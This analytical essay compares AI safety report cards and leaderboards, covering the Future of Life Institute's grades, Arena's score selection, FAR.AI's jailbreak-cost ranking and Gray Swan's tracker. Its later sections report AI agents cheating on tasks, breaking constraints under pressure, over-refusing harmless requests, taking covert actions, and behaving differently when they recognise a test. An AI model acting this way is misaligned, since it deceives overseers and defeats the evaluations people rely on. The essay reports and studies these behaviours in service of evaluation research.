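| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
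| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. "Current harms" covers safety benchmark scores, privacy, reported incidents and military use.

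Even the top-graded companies had large gaps. No company had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which are experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

### One sixth of a grade

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so raising any domain by a full letter adds about 0.17. A lab gains as much by disclosing more about its models as by producing a better plan for controlling superhuman AI. The disclosure may take a few weeks of writing, while nobody yet knows how to produce such a plan.

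Anthropic's D+ for existential safety counts as 1.3 to 1.7 points. If the reviewers had given Anthropic zero in that category, its overall score would have fallen by 0.22 to 0.28, to about 2.4, and it would still have earned a C+ and come first. A company could therefore top the index without any credible plan for the risk that worries the institute most.

The letter grades also make small differences look important. The published grades fit a rule that a company must reach a letter's full value to earn it. Under that rule, a C+ takes 2.3 points, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. In a domain with four reviewers, two grades one step higher (a C+ instead of a C, for example) would have raised OpenAI's domain score by 0.15 and its overall score by 0.025, enough for an overall C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed or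 how large the scores' margin of error is.

### Points for answering the survey

One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A third is whether the company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks.

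Nobody outside the panel knows how much these indicators counted. If every reviewer had weighted the ten indicators equally, getting full marks instead of none for the survey would have added 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score, enough to lift xAI from an F to a D-. A company's survey answers also count as evidence in other domains, where they might earn it more points.

Rewarding companies for answering questions is defensible, because a company that explains its whistleblowing rules gives employees and journalists a standard to hold it to. But answering questions doesn't make a company's models safer, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

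Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, though xAI had answered for the earlier editions. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, sees the response rate as progress. He says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that companies initially had little or no interest in taking part, and that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He gives no example, and he has an interest in the index appearing influential.

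Axios also points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. Mistral, which came last, complained that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argues that customers can add whatever controls they need and that outsiders can inspect the models. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops people from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, because stopping them is very hard once they have a copy. However, removing safeguards can harm people who never chose to use the model, so a rater concerned with external safety has good reason to include that indicator. Mistral also hasn't published the safety framework it promised in 2024, which a company can do even if its models are open-weight.

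### Has anyone gamed the grades?

Nobody has shown that a company gamed the index the way Volkswagen gamed emissions tests. The clearest problem is that companies can earn credit for promises they don't keep. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing the results of its safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. There is no evidence that xAI made this commitment to raise its score.

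The institute's reviewers try to catch such cases by comparing policies with conduct. They thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. They can only make this comparison when a dispute becomes public, so a company that keeps its disputes quiet could benefit. Some reviewers gave companies credit for having no reported retaliation against whistleblowers, while others thought there was not much to evaluate.

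The Future of Life Institute's web page also lists ways for each company to raise its future score "with relatively modest effort". Some suggestions fit that description, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, but the first suggestion for Anthropic is much harder, because it asks the company to restore its earlier commitment to pause development. Advice like this encourages gaming only if the easy suggestions raise scores as much as the hard ones, which is possible when every domain has the same weight.

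### Four raters, four ideas of safety

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, took a narrower approach for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management. They scored only the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25 percent on one it partly addresses, and up to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than one that it "may".

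Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33, while the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51 percent if it copied the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion. Most companies could therefore score far higher without inventing anything new. The gap was largest for governance, where companies can borrow practices such as internal audits from banks, and smallest for analysing risk. All twelve scored below 25 percent for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept.

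SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, which makes them much easier to dispute than the institute's confidential grades. But it scores whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could earn points for a danger threshold set far too high to catch anything.

G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Advice from risk specialists may well have improved the policy, but a rater that grades a document it helped write has a conflict of interest and probably knows which sentences will earn points. Companies outside the leading five had the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. They may have good ideas that the leaders should copy, or they may find it easier to make ambitious promises because their models are too weak for those promises to apply.

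AI Lab Watch was largely the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. Its July 2025 scorecard (Stein-Perlman, 2025) rated seven companies on actions that might prevent an AI catastrophe, including planning for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and described the site as mostly a collection of information. The scorecard has not changed since September 2025.

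The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades companies on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. When the first edition appeared, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, told Fortune (2023) that many top labs no longer released their models or datasets. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI 14, with most of the leading labs in the middle. Because the index measures openness, IBM's high score doesn't show that its models are unusually safe.

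| Rater | What it grades | How it reaches a score |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Policies, tests, research, conduct and disclosure | Experts' grades, with no fixed weights within a domain |
| SaferAI | The text of safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions that might prevent a catastrophe | One researcher's weighted judgments |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure about models, data and use | 100 indicators, each met or not |

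### Do the rankings agree?

Agencies that rate corporate sustainability also have to score something broad that nobody can measure directly. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. An investor could therefore get quite different advice depending on the agency.

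SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published ratings in December 2025, and five large AI companies appeared in both. Among those five, both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. SaferAI ranked Meta third, Google DeepMind fourth and xAI fifth, while the institute ranked Google DeepMind third, xAI fourth and Meta fifth. The rank correlation is 0.7, near the top of the range for correlations between sustainability ratings. By July 2026, Meta had overtaken xAI on the institute's list, which would raise the correlation with SaferAI's December scores to 0.9.

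That is weak evidence of agreement, because moving one of the five companies can change the figure a lot. The ratings also aren't independent. The institute uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research, and it uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-frameworks domain, although its own reviewers decide the grades. If SaferAI misread a policy, those reviewers might repeat the mistake.

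Berg and colleagues traced 56 percent of the disagreement between sustainability raters to measuring the same thing in different ways, 38 percent to counting different things, and 6 percent to weighting them differently. AI raters also count different things. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 21 percent. Stelling and colleagues say this is because they looked only at written commitments, and Meta's were more explicit.

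Raters also disagree when they assess roughly the same thing. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind's planning at 26 percent, Anthropic's at 14 and OpenAI's at 0. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a D for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F. Both raters ranked OpenAI last of the three, but they disagreed about which company was best.

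Changing the weights of the domains would have little effect on the institute's ranking, because the companies that lead in one domain tend to lead in the others. The grades would change more. If existential safety counted for half of the overall score instead of a sixth, Anthropic would drop from a C+ to a C.

These lists can give some help to buyers who only want to avoid the least careful companies, but someone choosing between Google DeepMind and Meta will find that the answer depends on the rater. Companies can also quote whichever list rates them best, though they can't hide bad ratings the way an issuer shopping for bond ratings can.

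### Four editions of grades

If the institute's index has pushed companies to improve, the grades should have risen since it began.

| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |

Four of the five have better grades than in 2024, though Anthropic's has not changed for a year and OpenAI's has recently fallen. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* counted 42 indicators in the first edition. The latest has 37 and adds incidents and military use. Some of the change in grades may come from these changes in method or from changes to the panel.

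In the domain grades, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improved most where publishing more documents helps. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic rose from a D+ for transparency to a B+ for information sharing, the domain that replaced it, but stayed at a D+ for existential safety. Google DeepMind rose from a D to a B- on information and stayed at a D for existential safety. The companies may have done the easier things first, but controlling superhuman AI is also an unsolved research problem, and the reviewers may expect more of a plan as the danger gets closer.

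Companies sometimes did what the Future of Life Institute wanted. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company with a published whistleblowing policy, and a year later Anthropic had one too. But in the meantime California had passed SB 53, a law that protects whistleblowers at AI labs and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report dangers. Meta improved after it published a longer safety framework in April 2026. The institute's reviewers noticed a change of attitude after Meta reshuffled its leadership, and legal deadlines were also approaching in Europe and the United States. The index may have helped in both cases, but nobody can separate its effect from these other causes.

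The best evidence that a report card can change behavior comes from the transparency index. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and the companies disclosed previously undisclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The average score rose from 37 to 58. In 2025 it fell to 40, partly because the researchers added indicators and companies, and partly because some companies became less open. The researchers suggested that leading labs want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to come first.

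A good grade would be a stronger incentive if it brought in customers, recruits or investors. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI report cards as Duong and Scott did for car safety awards. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that businesses use the index to judge how a supplier is run, but warns that it doesn't certify how safely a particular model performs. Publicity isn't guaranteed either. When Stein-Perlman launched the site in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, it was not on track to get the attention that had been part of its original goal.

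### How safety frameworks spread

People who believe in a race to the top can cite the spread of safety frameworks as evidence. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. By late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a framework.

The index can't have started the practice of publishing safety frameworks, because three leading labs had them before its first edition. Those labs' example probably influenced other companies early on. Governments later gave companies another reason to publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks, and all twelve companies in SaferAI's study had made that promise. Another six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, had made the promise but published nothing.

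Laws now require some of what companies once volunteered. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. Companies that sign the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index have published frameworks, and the institute noted that these became fuller as the legal deadlines approached.

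### How the promises weakened

Longer documents can contain weaker promises. The reviewers of the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence collection, described the changes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, but now says only that it will consider pausing if competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions. Nong said that Google DeepMind and Meta "voided those commitments entirely".

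Anthropic and OpenAI both gave reasons involving their rivals. When Anthropic published the new version of its policy in February 2026, it argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the competitor.

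Stelling and colleagues found less explanation for changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind had said that it "will" update its case for a model's safety as it learns more, but in the next version of its framework it said that it "may" do so if monitoring after release shows a need. The new version also lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk that competitors' models already pose. xAI replaced several firm commitments with "may" and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards.

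The argument about rivals has some merit, since a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model may be willing to hold back only if its rival does too. But if every lab measures its own risk against its competitors', one careless release lowers the standard for all of them, and the next can lower it again.

New laws may have weakened some promises too. Under SB 53, a company could be fined for breaking a firm commitment in its framework, which gives it a reason to write vague ones that are hard to break. This can't explain OpenAI's change, which came five months before the law was signed. A fine of $1 million is also tiny compared with the value of releasing a leading model, although a public finding that a lab broke its own rules might hurt it more. The law has also made some commitments clearer. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths or $1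 billion in damage from one incident, which is close to SB 53's definition.

Companies may also weaken a promise because they will soon have to keep it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. Nobody outside xAI knows whether it removed them to avoid having to keep its promise, and a lab may also remove an early threshold after finding that it was badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log explaining each change, and credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length.

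The institute's reviewers want each lab to restore its unconditional promise to pause. An unconditional promise would be stronger than a conditional one if labs kept it, but several have shown that they will withdraw it when keeping it hurts their business. A conditional promise could last longer if labs could check whether their rivals had met the conditions, but so far they can't. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for a coordinated pause, but the proposals don't specify what would start or end it, or who would decide.

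The retreat did not lower the labs' grades for their safety frameworks. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade rose from C to B-, OpenAI's from C to C+, Google DeepMind's from D+ to C, and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI had added its condition before this period, but Anthropic dropped its pledge during it. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The panel still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. The new version had added public risk reports every three to six months, and the extra detail evidently outweighed the dropped pledge in the grading.

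## Leaderboards that test AI models

Report cards grade a company largely on what it publishes, while safety leaderboards test its models, so writing a better policy doesn't raise its leaderboard score. Companies have found other ways to raise their scores, though, and the best-studied case involves a leaderboard that ranks models on capability.

### Publishing the best of 27 scores

Chatbot Arena, a website now known simply as Arena, opened in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the system for rating chess players. If two models have ratings A and B, the chance that the first one wins is

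P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64 percent of the time, and a model rated 17 points above its opponent should win about 52 percent of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model in private, then published only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. No academic lab tested any in that period, and Singh and colleagues suspect that only certain companies knew they could test privately.

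Publishing only the best of many scores inflates a rating even if every version is equally good, much as ratings shopping does for bonds. Suppose a company enters identical copies of a model that deserves a rating of 1,200. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each entry, and with 1,000 votes, luck typically moves a rating up or down by about 11 points.

| Identical copies tested | Average rating of the best one |
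|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,217 |
| 27 | 1,222 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by entering the same small model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can choose which result to publish benefits from that noise.

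The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage of their paper, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had to assume. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in.

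LMArena also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model. Suppose the 27 versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best-scoring version would then appear about 46 points above the average, and about 35 of those points would be real. But those 35 points would measure only how well the version wins votes on Arena, and it may not be more useful elsewhere.

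Llama 4 showed how large that gap can be. The version Meta entered, which it had customised to please human voters, took second place. The ordinary downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised.

Companies also received very different amounts of data from Arena. A company that runs its own model sees every request Arena sends it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30 percent. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test used an AI judge instead of human voters.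 Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised a public list of retired models from June 2025, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in contests while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that since September 2025, a model that a company tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. If luck raised a model's score by 22 points over its first 1,000 votes, pooling those votes with 2,000 new ones would cut that advantage to about 7 points.

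New votes don't remove the advantage a company gets from choosing the version that voters like best. Arena's rules from April 2026 still let companies test several versions and receive the results in private. Arena has tried to reduce the weight of popularity by also checking factual claims, and these checks count for 25 percent of a combined rating by default.

Arena may also face a conflict of interest, because a lab that buys its evaluations is paying the company that ranks it, much as a bond issuer pays a rating agency. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

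### When a safety benchmark measures capability

A safety leaderboard can mislead people even if nobody manipulates it, because its questions may measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, showed that many popular safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

Ren and colleagues collected many models' scores on capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. If a safety benchmark ranked five models in the same order as the capability score except for swapping the top two, the correlation would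 be 0.9. A lab could expect to move up a safety ranking that tracks capability this closely just by building a more capable model.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, largely rose with capability, according to a review of the result in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026). So did scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. But on MACHIAVELLI, which counts harmful acts in text adventure games, more capable models tended to behave worse.

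A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful to buyers, since a model that knows more facts will repeat fewer myths. But labs would have made the model more capable anyway, so rewarding them for it gives them no extra reason to work on safety. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would have a correlation near zero.

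Ren and colleagues studied the chat models of 2024, and some benchmarks of that generation no longer distinguish between current models. Stanford AIMS Lab lists two as saturated: XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous, and Anthropic Red Team, a collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers.

Newer tests put models under more pressure or let them act as agents, and capability doesn't guarantee a good score on them. FeedBagel's *New Benchmark Reveals High Rates of Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations* quotes a study of 12 models working toward performance targets. Depending on the model, they broke rules or ethical constraints in 1.3 to 71.4 percent of cases, and the worst was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable. One model isn't enough to establish a correlation between capability and score, so raters would have to repeat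 Ren's calculation on each new test.

*Pressure Reveals Character* tested 24 models and found that those that scored well in one category of alignment tended to score well in the others. That makes a single overall score more defensible. Ren and colleagues would also expect this pattern if all the categories partly measured capability.

### What it costs to defeat a model's safeguards

In July 2026, the Berkeley nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how cheaply an attacker could jailbreak them. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to help with something its safeguards should block. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will try another, so public safety depends on the available model with the weakest safeguards.

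In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. FAR.AI tried them on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, it began with 8 requests in each of the five areas and dropped any combination that failed on more than half of them. It then tried the combinations that passed this stage and a second one on all 72 requests in the area. A combination that worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 counted as a "universal" jailbreak.

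| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, which is why finding one was so cheap. The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. Claude and GPT could still be breakable despite their zeros, because even if none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

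An automated grader judged whether each attack had worked. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses and found that the grader had missed 23.6 percent of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes, so the real number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows. But Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would still count as jailbroken.

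The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and these are often more powerful. All four models are closed, meaning outsiders can't download them. If public safety depends on the weakest model, leaving out open-weight models is a serious gap, because users can try to remove their safeguards.

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which companies pass or fail regardless of their rank. To pass, a company must have reasonable, up-to-date protection, so that known or easily discovered attacks from FAR.AI's list can't reliably extract dangerous help from its model. Companies can do this with publicly described defences that their rivals already use. Passing doesn't certify a model as secure, but a failure shows that better engineering could have prevented the problem, so the company can't blame unsolved research problems.

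Claude and GPT both had perfect results from the start, and so did the previous versions of each. FAR.AI plans to make the tests harder as attacks and defences improve, as IIHS does with its car tests. Until then, the ranking puts pressure on Google and xAI but gives Anthropic and OpenAI little reason to improve further.

Publishing which models are easy to break might also help attackers choose one. FAR.AI withheld operational details from the public and gave the companies a full version before release so they could fix problems. An attacker can still use the ranking to decide where to start, but one willing to try several models would probably find the weak ones anyway.

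FAR.AI's announcement names no funders for the leaderboard. The organisation also works with some of the companies it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that it tests models for leading labs before release. A low ranking could damage those relationships, although FAR.AI was evidently willing to give two large companies bad results.

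A simple count of jailbreaks gives the same weight to one that exposes a little dangerous information as to one that exposes a lot. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed a scale for grading their severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) says the grades depend on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The scale resembles the scores that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

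Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that labs judge reported jailbreaks privately and have an incentive to play them down. A shared scale could address this, but it will help less if the labs, whose industry group designed the scale, also grade each jailbreak's severity. Even then, an outside researcher could use the same scale to dispute a lab's grade.

### Keeping the questions secret

FAR.AI asks how easily an attacker could find a reliable jailbreak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead reports how often individual attempts succeed, along with other kinds of bad behavior. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, covering dangers from chemical weapons to sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. These are some results for models released in November 2026:

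| Model | Chemical weapons: attempts that succeed | Biological weapons: attempts that succeed | Ordinary tasks on which the agent cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

A success rate of 1.4 percent is for a single attempt, and attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 percent chance, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 5.7 percent, the chance would be about 95 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban a user who keeps trying. Even so, the single-attempt rate is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker unless the company notices and stops them.

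Models from the same company can differ a lot. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days before Neon, cheated on 18.6 percent of tasks, more than twice Neon's rate. A company-level grade would hide that difference from a customer choosing between the two. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst.

Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that labs don't train on them, deliberately or by accident. This protects the scores from the kind of advantage companies gained from Arena's data. The protection is incomplete because testers usually have to send the questions to the company that runs a closed model, and the company could keep them unless its terms or a separate agreement forbade it. Secrecy also stops outsiders from repeating the tests or checking whether the questions are fair.

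Because the questions are private, the public has to trust Gray Swan, which sells AI security services and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, and nothing suggests that this connection affected OpenAI's good results, but an independent group would need access to the questions to confirm those results. Gray Swan also credits Meta on its cheating benchmark, so at least one AI developer apparently had some part in the tests.

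The tracker covers much more than FAR.AI's ranking, but it only measures how models behave in set tasks. It doesn't assess whether a lab protects its models from theft, or what the lab would do if it discovered a dangerous capability. Company report cards try to cover those questions.

### Refusing too much and refusing too little

The easiest way for a model to score well on a jailbreak test is to refuse everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces a Safety Index designed not to reward this. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. It uses four public tests and one from Artificial Analysis, which checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

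*FORTRESS* (2025), one of the public tests, pairs 500 harmful requests with 500 harmless ones. Its 2025 results show why the weighting matters. The first two columns below give each model's risk score and its score for refusing harmless requests, both out of 100, where lower is better. The last two give illustrative weighted averages of those scores, each subtracted from 100 so that higher is better. They don't use Artificial Analysis' own formula.

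| Model | Risk | Refusing harmless requests | Combined, equal weights | Combined, risk counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.1 | 60.9 | 37.5 |

o1 ranks first with equal weights, but Claude ranks first if risk gets more than about 69 percent of the weight. The right weight depends on how many refusals of harmless requests people would accept to stop one harmful answer, so no calculation can determine it.

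Including harmless requests may also make the index appeal more to buyers such as biologists, who want their legitimate questions answered. But these buyers might then choose the most permissive model on the list.

Artificial Analysis sells AI data and benchmarking services. It launched the index alongside a taxonomy of risks for businesses, developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. Gray Swan supported the work, as did AI21, Inflection, NAVER, Nous Research and other model developers. These developers could benefit if raters concentrate on risks that their models handle well. Artificial Analysis says that industry partners identified the harms in the first version as the most concerning.

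It makes sense to consult companies that build and use AI, because they know about practical risks that an outside rater might miss, but letting them decide what counts as safe makes less sense. The first version of Artificial Analysis's index covers requests that almost everyone would condemn. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy because the right answer often depends on judgment or context. The taxonomy includes deception by the model, but Artificial Analysis hasn't yet added it to the index. A model that lies to its users could therefore still score very well by refusing every harmful request.

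Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, but it runs open-weight models itself, without separate safety filters. That probably lowers the open models' scores. This method is reasonable for measuring external safety, since an attacker who downloads a model can also leave out the filters. But the score may understate how safe the model would be for a business that runs it with filters.

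### Has a ranking changed a product?

Labs respond to capability rankings. Meta, for example, built a special version of Llama 4 that did well on Arena, but this raised Meta's ranking more than it improved the model people could download.

There is less evidence that labs respond to safety rankings. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks. FAR.AI's leaderboard did not exist yet, so the companies were responding to the test results rather than to a public ranking. Private tests may have contributed to the two companies' perfect results in 2026, but both had also spent more than a year improving their defences.

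xAI's models improved in one area too. Timm and colleagues found ten expert-designed universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But xAI released Grok 4.5 before FAR.AI published the ranking, and the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four areas. The other two safety leaderboards were only days old in early December 2026, so labs had hardly had time to respond to them.

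New models from xAI and Google will provide better evidence of whether the ranking leads labs to improve their safeguards. If those safeguards improve mainly in the areas that FAR.AI tests, just as cars improved mainly on the side that IIHS crash-tested, the ranking would be a likely cause.

### When a model knows it is being tested

All these leaderboards assume that a model behaves in tests roughly as it does in ordinary use. But a language model may learn to recognise safety tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, without anyone intending it to. Volkswagen, by contrast, had to write software that recognised an emissions test.

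In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well be better at telling the two apart.

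A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information from users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less common. The researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

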